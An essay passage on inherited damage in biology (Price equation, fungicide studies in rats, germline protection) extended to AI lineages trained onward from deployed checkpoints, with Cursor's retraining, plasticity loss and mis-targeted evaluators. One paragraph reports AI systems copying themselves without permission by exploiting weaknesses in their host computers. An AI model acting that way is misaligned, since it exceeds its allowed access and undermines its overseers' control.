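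An inherited illness does harm whether or not conditions change, so the interval between changes matters much less here than how fast damage reaches the young and how fast selection removes it.

### The Price equation

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates these two effects. For any trait *x*, the average changes from one generation to the next by

Δ*x̄* = Cov(*w*, *x*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*x*)/*w̄*,

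where *w* is an individual's number of offspring and *w̄* is the average number. The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *x*), is positive if individuals with high values of the trait have more offspring than others, and negative if they have fewer. If everyone has the same value, it is zero. The second term is the effect of transmission. Δ*x* is the difference between a parent and its average offspring, and parents with more offspring count for more.

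Suppose half the birds in the wood have no lead in their bodies and the other half have 2 units, so the average is 1. Birds without lead raise three young each, and the others raise one. Three quarters of the chicks have lead-free parents, so if chicks started with their parents' level, the average would fall to 0.5. But suppose every parent also picks up 0.3 units before laying and passes this on. The chicks' average is then 0.8, because selection has lowered it by 0.5 and transmission has raised it by 0.3. If each parent picked up 0.5 units, the two effects would cancel out.

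Day and Bonduriansky (2011), in *A Unified Approach to the Evolutionary Consequences of Genetic and Nongenetic Inheritance*, write one equation of this kind for genes and another for everything else that parents pass on, such as chemical marks on DNA, nutrients or habits. They also allow parents to survive alongside their offspring. For a nongenetic state *y*, the equation is

*W̄*Δ*ȳ* = Cov(*W*, *y*) + E(*b*Δ*y*_offspring) + E(*p*Δ*y*_parent),

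where *b* is the number of surviving offspring, *p* is the parent's own chance of surviving to the next time step, and *W* is their sum. (Day and Bonduriansky write *h* for *y*, but *h* has a different meaning below.) The last term covers changes in the surviving parents themselves.

For genes, the last two terms are usually close to zero, because DNA changes little during a lifetime and cells copy it accurately. A nongenetic state can change a lot both during life and during transmission to offspring, so damage can enter through either term while selection acts against it.

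### When transmission works against selection

One of Day and Bonduriansky's examples is a useful new gene variant that has no effect if it carries a silencing mark. Most offspring inherit their parent's state, marked or unmarked, but the rest acquire the mark whatever state the parent was in. Selection favours unmarked carriers of the variant, and transmission keeps adding marks. While the variant is rare, its unmarked carriers can keep increasing only if

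(1 + *s*/2)τ > 1,

where *s* measures the variant's benefit and τ is the probability that an offspring inherits its parent's state. With *s* = 1, an unmarked carrier has one and a half times as many offspring as other individuals, so τ must be above two thirds.

If more than a third of offspring acquire the mark anew, the useful variant spreads at first, but marks soon silence every copy. The variant then has no effect, so selection can't favour it and it stops spreading. If fewer than a third acquire the mark, the variant takes over the population. Some individuals still carry the mark, because new marks appear as fast as selection removes old ones. Without inherited marks, the variant would always take over and everyone would benefit.

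The same arithmetic applies to any lasting damage that the young of healthy parents can acquire. If healthy birds have only 1 percent more young than damaged ones, the healthy type survives only if fewer than about one in a hundred of its chicks become damaged. Selection therefore keeps out mild damage less easily than severe damage. Haig (2007), in *Weismann Rules! OK?*, similarly argues that the more copying errors of any kind there are, the larger an advantage must be for selection to preserve it. Haig therefore expects important adaptations to be in the DNA sequence rather than in the less accurately copied marks on it.

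Partial transmission can also slow the spread of an advantageous type. In another of Day and Bonduriansky's models, the RNA molecules that a gene produces determine the phenotype, and offspring can inherit a parent's RNA without its gene. An advantageous type spreads quickly at first if offspring almost always or almost never inherit the RNA, and most slowly at some intermediate rate of RNA inheritance. At that rate, the gene doesn't reliably produce the phenotype, and the phenotype isn't stable enough to spread without the gene. This resembles Paenke's fitness valley, although the environment doesn't change in this model.

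### How damage accumulates

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how much damage can build up if selection doesn't remove any. Suppose each bird suffers an amount of damage *d* during its life and passes on a fraction *h* of all the damage it has, both inherited and new. If a parent's total load is *L*, its young will have a load of *hL* + *d* by the end of their own lives. The load stops rising when it reaches

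*L* = *d*/(1 − *h*).

With *h* = 0.5, the final load is twice the damage of one lifetime. With *h* = 0.9, it is ten times that damage, and the population takes 22 generations to come within 10% of that level. With *h* = 1, the load grows without limit. Anything a lineage copies exactly has *h* = 1, including faults in an AI model's saved parameters.

Short experiments can't distinguish a very high *h* from a perfect one. After ten generations, the load is 9.6*d* with *h* = 0.99 and 10*d* with *h* = 1, although the first will level off at 100*d* and the second will keep growing.

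The fraction *h* reduces both the damage a parent inherited and the damage it acquired, whereas the carry-over, λ, reduces only the latter. Under the carry-over formula, the load would grow by λ*d* every generation, without limit, however small λ is. To keep the load finite without selection, a lineage has to erase some of the old damage as well as keep out some of the new.

### Adding a benefit

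Suppose the same route also carries something useful, such as the parent's feeding habit, which adds *B* to the log growth rate if the young inherit it in full. Damage lowers the log growth rate by its own amount. The habit doesn't build up over generations, because a chick can't do better than hatch with the right one. The young therefore gain *hB* from inheritance and lose *hd*/(1 − *h*), the part of the load that comes from their ancestors. Inheritance does more good than harm if

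*h* < 1 − *d*/*B*,

and the best fraction to pass on is 1 − √(*d*/*B*).

If a lifetime's damage is 1 percent of the benefit, passing on 90 percent is best and gives a net gain of 0.81*B*. Passing on 99 percent gives no gain, and above that the population would do better to pass on nothing. If the damage is a quarter of the benefit, the best fraction to pass on is one half, and the break-even point is three quarters. If the damage is at least as large as the benefit, passing on nothing is best.

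The result depends on damage building up over generations while the benefit doesn't. If each generation could also add to the skill, inheritance would be worthwhile whenever the gain in skill outweighed the added damage. The calculation also assumes that a parent can't pass on the habit without the damage. According to Bonduriansky and colleagues, Lachmann and Jablonka expected selection to favour trait-specific mechanisms, which could separate the two.

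### When selection can remove the damage

In these calculations every bird has the same load, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and selection can't reduce the load, however harmful it is. Haig (2011), in *Lamarck Ascending!*, makes the same point about responses to the environment. If all individuals have the same ability to respond and differ only because they or their ancestors met different conditions, current selection has no heritable differences to act on.

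Now suppose that damage comes as separate injuries that strike birds at random, with an average of *d* per lifetime. Each injury reduces a bird's number of young by a fraction *s*, and each chick inherits it with probability *h*. In a large population, the average load settles at

*d*/(1 − *h*(1 − *s*)).

Selection has the same effect here as erasing a fraction *s* of the damage each generation. The table shows the final load when each injury reduces the number of young by 10 percent.

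| Fraction passed on | Everyone damaged alike | Injuries at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *d* | *d* |
| 0.5 | 2*d* | 1.8*d* |
| 0.9 | 10*d* | 5.3*d* |
| 0.99 | 100*d* | 9.2*d* |
| 1 | no limit | 10*d* |

Selection makes little difference if the young inherit half the damage, but a very large difference if they inherit nearly all of it. Selection works less well in a small population, where the least damaged lineages can die out by chance.

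Even when all individuals are equally exposed, selection can still act if some genotypes are more sensitive than others. If one genotype suffers damage *d* per lifetime and another suffers 2*d*, their loads differ by *d* without inheritance, but eventually by 10*d* with *h* = 0.9. Bonduriansky and colleagues suggest that inherited illness could in this way help selection remove the most susceptible genotypes. It could also drive the population to extinction first. They note that no theoretical study had yet examined these effects.

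### One exposure to a fungicide

The best-known experiments on inherited damage used rats. In *Epigenetic Transgenerational Actions of Endocrine Disruptors and Male Fertility*, Anway, Cupp and colleagues (2005) treated pregnant rats with vinclozolin, a fungicide that blocks male hormones, then bred four generations of descendants without further treatment. In more than 90 percent of the males they examined, sperm-forming cells died at about twice the rate seen in untreated lines. Sperm counts were about 20 percent lower, and sperm motility was 25 to 35 percent lower. The defect was as common in the fourth generation as in the first.

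Effects in the first two generations are not evidence of inheritance, because the fungicide reached both the embryos and the cells inside them that would later become eggs and sperm. *Endocrine-disrupting chemicals in male reproductive health* explains that the treated female's great-grandchildren are the first descendants without direct exposure.

The defect had little effect on reproduction. Four of the 50 males in the treated line became completely infertile, compared with none of 42 in the untreated line. If the treatment made no difference, all four would be in the treated line about 8 percent of the time. The fertile males had litters of normal size. Anway and Skinner (2008) report that when males lived for up to 14 months, 50 percent developed prostate disease, 35 percent kidney disease and 15 percent tumours. But rats can breed at about three months, so illness this late hardly changes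 how many young they have. Selection would therefore remove such damage very slowly, even in a population where only some lineages had it.

In the accumulation model, damage from a single exposure fades in proportion to *h*^*t*, so a defect that stays equally common for four generations suggests an *h* close to 1. *20 Generation Study* (Korolenko, Nilsson and colleagues, 2026) followed a treated line for twenty generations and still found more disease than normal. According to Washington State University's *Toxic exposure creates disease risk over 20 generations*, the disease rate stayed roughly steady until about the 15th generation and then rose. By the 16th to 18th generations, mothers or whole litters were dying during birth.

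Since only the first ancestor received the fungicide, the study shows how long damage can last but not how repeated exposures add up. The late rise doesn't fit the simple model, in which a load can't grow without new damage. Perhaps the altered state gets worse by itself. Harmful mutations that spread by chance in a small breeding colony could also produce such a rise.

*Transgenerational epigenetic effects from male exposure to endocrine-disrupting compounds* notes that most research on the inherited effects of vinclozolin comes from Michael Skinner's group. Skinner co-authored all these rat studies. The results also vary. A later experiment by the group, reported in *Vinclozolin induced epigenetic transgenerational inheritance of pathologies and sperm epimutation biomarkers* (Nilsson, King and colleagues, 2018), found few abnormalities in the first two generations but more testis, prostate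 and kidney disease in the third, which would not happen if the damage simply faded over generations.

The mouse experiments in *Exposure to Endocrine Disruptor Induces Transgenerational Epigenetic Deregulation of MicroRNAs* suggest that the dose affects whether damage persists across generations. A low dose reduced male fertility by 8 percent in the first generation, and fertility returned to normal in the next two. A dose a hundred times higher reduced it by 12 percent in all three generations. If these figures are reliable, *h* varies with the dose, because only the effects of the larger dose persisted. Anway and colleagues said their own doses were higher than animals would probably encounter in the environment, whereas Skinner describes the dose in the twenty-generation study as below what an average person might eat.

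### Other harmful inheritances

Bonduriansky and colleagues also collect examples from diet, temperature and pollution. In the Australian plant *Wahlenbergia tumidifructa*, parents grown in warm or dry conditions produced seeds that survived heat at most half as long as seeds from parents grown in cool, wet conditions. Long-lived seeds can carry a plant population through several bad years, so this loss could make the population more vulnerable just as conditions worsen.

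When female mice ate a high-fat diet, the next two generations had larger bodies, and the grandchildren also responded less well to insulin. The great-grandsons, however, cleared sugar from the blood better than control mice did. A single exposure can evidently have several effects of different durations. *Epigenetic regulation in early embryogenesis* reports that high blood sugar in the womb alters the metabolism of the grandchildren but not the great-grandchildren, so direct exposure could explain the whole effect.

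In humans, researchers have linked plentiful food when a grandfather was 9 to 12 years old with a higher risk of death in his sons' sons. This is weaker evidence than the animal experiments, because nobody assigned the diets at random and families pass on much else besides germ cells.

Some inherited changes do harm only in the wrong conditions. When mothers of the marine animal *Bugula neritina* had lived with copper pollution, their larvae resisted copper better than others but grew and survived less well in clean water. This is a conflicting change rather than damage in the strict sense, because it helps larvae that meet copper, whereas inherited kidney disease isn't useful in any conditions.

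### Why a protected germline might evolve

A lineage can reduce its load by limiting damage to the cells it passes on or by erasing more of that damage. A protected germline could do both. A barrier against damage would also be useful in changing conditions, unlike Rivoire and Leibler's barrier against developmental noise.

Cells make copying errors when they divide, and their metabolism damages them while they work. If an embryo sets its future germ cells aside early, they can divide less often and do little other work. Thomas Kirkwood's 1977 disposable soma theory was based on the fact that accurate repair uses energy. He proposed that an organism may leave more young if it reserves the best repair for its germ cells and lets the rest of the body deteriorate.

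In *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), Leo Buss proposed a different advantage of separating the germ cells from the rest of the body early in development. A mutant cell that multiplies at the body's expense could also produce a large share of the eggs or sperm, and the offspring would inherit the mutation. Early separation keeps mutations that arise later elsewhere in the body from reaching the germ cells.

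*Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Metazoan Germline* (Radzvilavicius and colleagues, 2016) models how early separation affects mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Mitochondria have their own DNA, and each cell contains many of them, some of which may be faulty. When a cell divides, its mitochondria are split at random between the two new cells. After many divisions, some cells have mostly good mitochondria and others mostly faulty ones. Eggs that form late therefore differ more from one another, and selection can remove the worst. But every extra round of copying adds new faults.

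In terms of the Price equation, setting germ cells aside later increases both the variation that selection can act on and the damage that enters through transmission. In the model, it is better to set them aside late when mitochondrial DNA mutates slowly and early when it mutates quickly.

### Organisms without early separation

The main objection to these theories is that plants and many animals, including sponges and corals, have survived for hundreds of millions of years without early separation. It therefore can't be necessary for keeping inherited damage within bounds.

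The mitochondrial model can explain this, since mitochondrial DNA mutates slowly in most plants and in sponges and corals. These low mutation rates give the model some support, but plants and active animals differ in many other ways that might explain the timing. Plants also have other protections. The stem cells at their growing tips, which give rise to eggs and pollen as well as stems and leaves, divide rarely. A badly damaged branch may produce few seeds or none, so selection can act among the parts of a single plant.

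The objection does not affect Weismann's argument. Haig points out that, contrary to a common account, Weismann thought it unimportant for heredity whether germ cells separate early or late. Weismann's doubt that bodily changes could be translated into hereditary ones applies to plants such as oaks as much as to animals such as mice.

### Haig's account of useful inheritance

Haig asks in *Lamarck Ascending!* why repeated use of an organ shouldn't make it weaker in each generation instead of stronger. Inheriting the effects of use doesn't in itself ensure improvement. If offspring do inherit mostly useful changes, Haig thinks the only credible explanation is earlier natural selection.

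In Haig's hypothetical example, severe winters leave a mark on a parent's germ cells that gives its offspring denser hair. The DNA sequence partly determines whether cold produces the mark and what the mark does. Lineages in which cold produced thinner hair would leave fewer descendants, so selection would gradually remove harmful responses and refine useful ones. Haig therefore treats such marks as switches that genes have evolved to deal with different conditions. Mild winters could reset the switch, so it would not drive a lineage ever further in one direction.

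Haig argues that a blacksmith's sons could in principle inherit stronger arms if selection had built a system that detected their father's muscles and altered his germ cells accordingly. Weismann had compared such inheritance to a telegram that is sent in German and arrives in Chinese. Haig replies that a translator along the way would solve this problem, but that something has to produce the translator.

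An experiment that Haig describes suggests that a lineage can erase harmful marks between generations without losing the instructions for making a body. Researchers disabled a gene that mouse stem cells need to maintain the methyl marks on their DNA. The cells could still multiply but could no longer form specialised tissues. When the researchers restored the gene, the cells recovered this ability, and their DNA passed through the germline to normal, fertile offspring. Haig concludes that the DNA sequence contained what the cells needed to rebuild the correct pattern of marks.

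The rebuilding may also be vulnerable to damage. In the rat studies, vinclozolin affected the testes of male offspring if the mother received it between days 8 and 15 of pregnancy, but not between days 15 and 20. Anway and colleagues note that germ cells rebuild their marks during the earlier period, and suspect that the fungicide disrupts this process.

Haig's account explains useful responses only to conditions that a lineage has met repeatedly. No rat population had been exposed to a synthetic fungicide for long, so selection could not have shaped how their germ cells responded to it. Selection could remove a harmful response in future generations, but only if some rats had DNA that made them less sensitive and the illness affected how many young they raised.

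## Training AI models onward from deployed versions

Developers have to choose whether to start training a new AI model from the version customers have been using or from an older version that no customer used. Starting from the customers' version lets the new model keep what the old one learned for them. Animals have no such choice. Weismann's puzzle of how a stronger muscle could alter a germ cell doesn't arise for AI models, because a model's learning and its successor's starting point are both lists of numbers that a computer can copy exactly.

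### Releases as generations

Models that write text or code are large neural networks. Developers first train a base model to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, then train it further for specific tasks, such as answering questions or editing programs. A network's parameters are the numbers that set the strength of its connections. A checkpoint is a saved set of parameters, and a deployed checkpoint is one that people have used.

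Lo and Zhao list AI counterparts for the terms of their model. A generation corresponds to one cycle of improving a model or agent, and inheritance is Lamarckian if later models inherit learned improvements. The terms of the other inheritance models translate in much the same way.

| In the models of inheritance | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Generation | One release |
| Inborn disposition | The parameters from which training for a release starts |
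| Learning | The training for that release |
| Carry-over (λ) | How much of the deployed checkpoint's change from the base model enters its successor |
| Environment | The mix of tasks and users |
| Cue | The prompt and the other text that comes with it (the context) |
| Change interval (*T*) | The number of releases between changes in demand |

A developer who continues training from the deployed checkpoint chooses λ = 1, and one who restarts from the untouched base model chooses λ = 0. A developer could also apply the carry-over formula literally and start from the average of the two sets of parameters, though the resulting network won't necessarily behave halfway between the two models.

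Restarting matches Paenke's birds that learn but pass nothing on, not Lo and Zhao's Darwinian lineages, so developers can't use Lo and Zhao's adaptation times to estimate how much time a restart wastes. Even when λ = 0, the old model still has some influence on the new one if developers train the new one on records of how people used the old one.

The comparison with Lamarck is older than these models. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create artificial organisms that reproduce and evolve. They expected this evolution to be extremely fast because inheritance would be partly Lamarckian, as it already is in human culture. At first, humans would modify the organisms' "genomes" for commercial purposes, as engineers revise a car's blueprints. Later, the organisms might become intelligent enough to make these changes themselves.

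Farmer and Belin use "Lamarckian" in a broader sense than it has in the models. In their example, a giraffe realises that its young would benefit from longer necks and engineers them. The parent acquires only the idea, since it doesn't stretch its own neck. Lo and Zhao, who cite the essay as a forerunner, treat deliberate search for improvements as a separate mechanism from inherited learning. AI developers use both mechanisms. They pass on what a checkpoint learned when they continue its training, and they search deliberately for improvements, as the giraffe does, when they design a better network.

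### Models retrained on their users

Two well-documented cases come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI models. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model by reinforcement learning on which suggestions users accept and reject.

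Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the programmer is at least 25 percent likely to accept it. Cursor could then give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25 percent. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model could make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

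The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28 percent higher. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so the model improved almost entirely by making fewer unwanted suggestions.

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, described the same approach for Composer, a model for larger programming tasks. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from sessions with the current checkpoint and turns users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's parameters, tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. In comparisons among users of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed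 in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

Both models carry over fully from one checkpoint to the next. Cursor has a strong reason for this, because its training method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own actions. Once the model's parameters change, records of its earlier actions are out of date, so Cursor releases the new checkpoint to collect fresh ones. If Cursor went back to the base model for every update, it would have to train that model on another model's behaviour, which makes training harder and more likely to overshoot.

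Neither set of figures shows how much inheritance contributed, because each compares a newer model with an older one. To measure its contribution, Cursor would have to train a copy of the base model with the same effort and compare it with the continued checkpoint.

Cursor seems to have restarted training between major versions. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, the company built Composer 2.5 on the same open checkpoint as Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If training did begin again at K2.5, Composer 2.5 inherited none of Composer 2's parameter changes directly, but it benefited from better training methods and 25 times as many artificial practice tasks, which is closer to what Farmer and Belin's giraffe did. Cursor was also training a much larger model from scratch. A larger network has a different set of parameters, so the old ones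 can't simply be copied into it.

It is not publicly known how common it is to train from deployed checkpoints. Jackson and colleagues called the Tab approach unusual. They wrote that most other providers train on fixed data sets or use paid labellers, and release a new model only every few months. This is one company's description of its competitors, and it concerns frequent retraining on users' reactions. A provider that releases models less often could still start each one from the previous release without disclosing it.

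### What the models predict

The table below shows what the models of inheritance imply for AI releases in the simplest case. The two possible demands are opposites, and the base model lies halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each. Training for a release closes half the gap between the model's starting point and the current demand (ℓ = 0.5). The numbers in the table are the gaps that remain at release.

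| Release | Restart from base | Continue, demand lasts | Continue, demand reverses every release | The same, but the context shows which demand applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

If the demand lasts, continuing from the deployed checkpoint soon works much better than restarting. If the demand reverses with every release and nothing in the context reveals it, the continued model does worse than the restarted one from the second release on. If the context does reveal it, the model can learn a separate response to each kind of prompt and improve each response whenever training returns to it. De Bruin and colleagues got an analogous result by giving their robots a direction sensor.

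With slower reversals, continuing does better on average once each demand lasts more than about √(6/ℓ) releases, which is four releases at ℓ = 0.5 and eight at ℓ = 0.1. The same change in the world can therefore be slow for one lineage and fast for another. A month-long demand spans 144 of Composer's five-hour cycles but less than one release cycle for a company that releases a model every three months.

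De Bruin and colleagues compare their robots with foraging animals, which may benefit from inheriting knowledge of which foods are safe even though the location of food keeps changing. A coding model's general skill at finding errors is like knowing which foods are safe, and a particular project's conventions are like the location of food. The project's files usually accompany the request, so the model can look up the conventions there.

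Language models also have an advantage over the robots, because a base model has already learned from ordinary text to respond differently to different contexts, whereas a robot lineage needed several generations before its newborns used the sensor. The last column may therefore understate how well the early releases would do. It may also overstate how well the later ones would do, because it rests on the assumption that training on one kind of prompt doesn't affect the response to the other.

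### Warm starts

A warm start is training that begins from an already trained network. Ash and Adams showed in 2020 that this can do harm even when the task stays the same. They trained image classifiers on part of a data set and then on all of it. These classifiers fitted the training images as well as classifiers trained on the whole set from the beginning, but did worse on new images. The carry-over models don't predict this, because in them an inherited improvement is as good as one learned afresh.

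As a remedy, Ash and Adams proposed shrinking all the old parameters towards zero and adding a little random noise before training continued. A new network's parameters are random numbers around zero, so this is the carry-over formula with λ between 0 and 1, plus mutation. It removed most of the disadvantage and still saved training time. Intermediate values of λ could be the worst choice in Paenke's switching environments, but here the target did not change.

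A developer who restarts a language model from its base is still making a warm start, since the base model has already been through long training. The developer is choosing between an earlier and a later version of the model, and the earlier one can be the better starting point. In 2025, Springer and colleagues took a language model with a billion parameters at two points in its initial training, after 2.3 trillion and after 3 trillion tokens, and trained both versions to follow instructions. The version with more initial training did more than 2 percent worse on several standard tests.

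### Forgetting

Training on a new task can also destroy a network's ability to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This harms a lineage only if the old ability is still needed or becomes needed again. Users wouldn't notice, for example, if a model lost the ability to write in a programming language nobody uses any more. But most releases have to keep nearly all the abilities of the previous one. If each release is trained from the last, losses can build up, whereas restarting from the base model limits them to what one round of training can cause.

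How much a language model forgets depends on how developers train it. In 2025, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared two methods of training models on new tasks, including mathematics and using software tools. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts preserved earlier abilities better than training on worked examples, at similar performance on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lo and Zhao use the same quantity for growth regret.

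This suggests that Cursor's way of training should cause relatively little forgetting per update. But while the divergence is small, it grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so ten equal updates in the same direction produce about a hundred times the divergence of one, and ten in unrelated directions about ten times. If the pattern that Shenfeld and colleagues found holds over many releases, a lineage trained toward one lasting demand would move furthest from its base model and so risk the most forgetting. The carry-over models account for the advantage of such a demand but not for this risk.

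Cues in a prompt can indicate which of two conflicting behaviours a user wants, but they help only if the model can still produce both. If one release is trained only on requests for short answers and the next only on requests for long ones, the second round may erode the model's ability to give short answers, even though every prompt states the desired length. A direct test could train two lineages on these alternating requests, one with the length stated and one without, and compare both with models retrained from the base model each round. Sasaki and Tokoro's networks did badly when they passed on what they had learned from only part of the problem, so mixing some older requests into each round should help the continued lineages.

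### Losing the ability to learn

A network can retain everything it learned and still become worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues found this loss in small image-recognition networks after long training on changing data. It began earlier in smaller networks.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in language models. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding those that represent the vocabulary). Each model learned from 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then started again with English, for up to 48 cycles.

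After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its prediction errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so the lineage never learned Vietnamese. At the start of each language, they also reset the optimiser, the part of the training program that keeps running averages of recent changes. Any loss of learning ability therefore had to be in the parameters, the part a successor would inherit.

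At first, experience with other languages helped the larger models. Their average error while learning Vietnamese fell by about 0.5 percent in the model with 53 million parameters and by more than 1.5 percent in the largest. But models of every size eventually got worse. The two smallest did so from the first cycle on, while the one with 83 million parameters did so only after the seventh, when it had processed about 280 billion tokens. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size.

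The early phase of this fits the first prediction, since the inherited parameters make learning faster. The models of inheritance don't cover the later phase, because they treat the ability to learn as fixed. If ℓ itself declines, a lineage may never finish adapting, even to a demand that stays the same. Suppose training for the first release closes 10 percent of the gap, and the fraction of the remaining gap that training closes then shrinks by 5 percent with every release. About 13 percent of the original gap would never be closed, however many releases followed.

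The models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed the languages throughout instead of presenting them in turn. Long training can evidently cause the loss without any abrupt change, so a lineage can lose plasticity even when the demands on it are stable. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured several changes that accompany the loss, including growing parameter values and units that have stopped responding, but didn't find a single cause that developers could monitor or correct.

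These results don't show that developers should restart. The researchers compared each model with itself after one cycle, not with a new network. A model that has lost some plasticity might still learn Vietnamese faster than a network that has not been trained on any language. The measured gains were also small, and the largest model had 314 million parameters, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. For models of that size, the experiment gives reason only to expect that the decline comes later.

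### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike birds, developers can choose which ancestor the next generation takes after. If a new checkpoint does badly in tests, they can discard it and train another from the same parent. They can also keep old checkpoints and, when an earlier demand returns, train from one that dates from the last time it applied. If demands reverse regularly, developers could then avoid most of the loss in the fourth column of the table by copying each model's grandparent instead of its parent.

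Developers also keep few lineages. Selection requires variation between individuals, and a company with a single current checkpoint has almost none. It can create some by training several candidates and choosing between them, but the strength of that selection depends on its tests and budget rather than on birth rates. Results about which lineage eventually takes over a population therefore have little bearing on a company's next release.

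A more important difference is that one model serves many environments at once. Suppose 30 percent of users want long answers and 70 percent want short ones, and score short as 0 and long as 1. A model that can't tell the users apart minimizes its mean squared error by giving answers of length 0.3. If the share who want long answers rises to 40 percent, the best compromise moves to 0.4. A successor that inherits 0.3 has an error of 0.25, compared with 0.24 for one that has fully adjusted. A model that could read each user's preference from the context would have no error. In a mixed population, inheriting an outdated compromise may therefore matter much less than failing to use the context.

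Mixed use also turns sudden reversals into gradual shifts, which favour inheritance, and it gives a model both kinds of request within a single generation, so it can learn to tell them apart. Splitting up the users would remove some of this protection. The Composer team is considering versions for particular organisations or types of work, each of which would face a narrower range of demands. A version that stayed with one organisation would probably face fewer conflicts, but moving it to another could be a much bigger change than any the general model encounters.

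In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two kinds of scenario for AI systems that can evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection comes from an open environment. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they name Lamarckian inheritance, in which learned improvements are written back into heritable form, as one reason evolvable AI systems could evolve faster than living things. Cursor's lineages clearly fit the breeder scenario, since the company chooses the reward and decides what to release.

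The philosopher Maarten Boudry responded that evolvable AI is still "domesticated, not feral", and that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close a dangerous Darwinian process is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they point to AI systems that have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They accept that this did not come from evolution, but argue that such copying could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

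They also argue that breeding can go wrong while humans are still in control. As AI systems become more complex, developers have to judge their behaviour through tests, which are bad at revealing rare failures. A fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks has only about a 1 percent chance of showing up in a test of 1,000. At Tab's 400 million requests a day, it would appear about 4,000 times daily, and every checkpoint trained onward from the faulty one would start with it.

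## Inherited faults and wrong targets in AI lineages

A test that measures the right thing can still miss a rare fault, but if a test measures the wrong thing, training moves every successor towards the fault. Lo and Zhao prove how this happens in a version of their model where agents search for improvements and an evaluator chooses among the results.

### Searching among variants

In each generation, an agent makes *n* variants of its current behaviour. Each variant closes a random fraction of the remaining gap to the optimum, with every value between zero and a limit ρ equally likely. The evaluator picks the variant closest to the optimum, and learning then closes a fraction ℓ of what is left. If the best variant closes a fraction *b*, the new gap is

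(1 − ℓ)(1 − *b*) × the old gap.

With one variant, ρ = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.10, search closes a quarter of the gap on average. Growth regret then shrinks at a long-run rate of 0.82 per generation, compared with 0.21 for inherited learning alone. It falls to 1 percent of its starting value in 6.2 generations instead of 22. Ten variants reduce the time only to 3.9 generations, because no variant can close more than half the gap. If ρ is 1, adding variants raises the rate without limit, though each adds less than the one before.

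When variants use up resources, it is more efficient to search less on hard problems. Suppose each variant uses 5 percent of the resources that a generation of learning does. With ℓ = 0.10, adaptation then takes the fewest resources with nine variants per generation at ρ = 1, five at ρ = 0.5, three at ρ = 0.2 and none at ρ = 0.005.

In this model, no variant is ever worse than its parent. Real changes to a program often break something, so the gain from search would also depend on how reliably the evaluator detects bad changes.

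### An evaluator with the wrong target

Suppose that search, evaluation and learning all aim at a target *p*′ that differs from the true optimum. Lo and Zhao prove that the lineage approaches *p*′ as fast in the long run as it would have approached the true optimum, and that its true regret levels off at the regret of *p*′. They also prove that natural selection, which depends on actual offspring and not on the evaluator, can still correct the population, at twice that remaining regret per generation.

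Let the optimum move from 0.40 to 0.60, as in Lo and Zhao's earlier example, while the evaluator aims at 0.55. The remaining regret is

0.6 log(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.0051.

The lineage therefore approaches the wrong target at a rate of 0.82 per generation, while selection corrects the population at 0.010, about eighty times more slowly. The table, calculated from the same equations, shows how both kinds of regret change in a typical lineage, as percentages of their starting values.

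| Generation | Inclination | Regret measured by the evaluator | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 19% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.548 | 0.03% | 6.9% |
| 20 | 0.550 | below 0.0001% | 6.3% |

By the tenth generation, the evaluator detects almost nothing left to improve, and true regret has nearly stopped falling. Making ten variants instead of one raises the first rate from 0.82 to 1.43 but leaves the second rate at 0.010, so more search only gets the lineage to 0.55 sooner.

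If one agent in 10,000 already had the right behaviour when the environment changed, its descendants would typically make up only about 2 percent of the population after 1,000 generations. The population would need nearly 1,900 generations on average to bring true regret down to 1 percent. Correction is slow because the error is small, so the correct lineage has only a small advantage.

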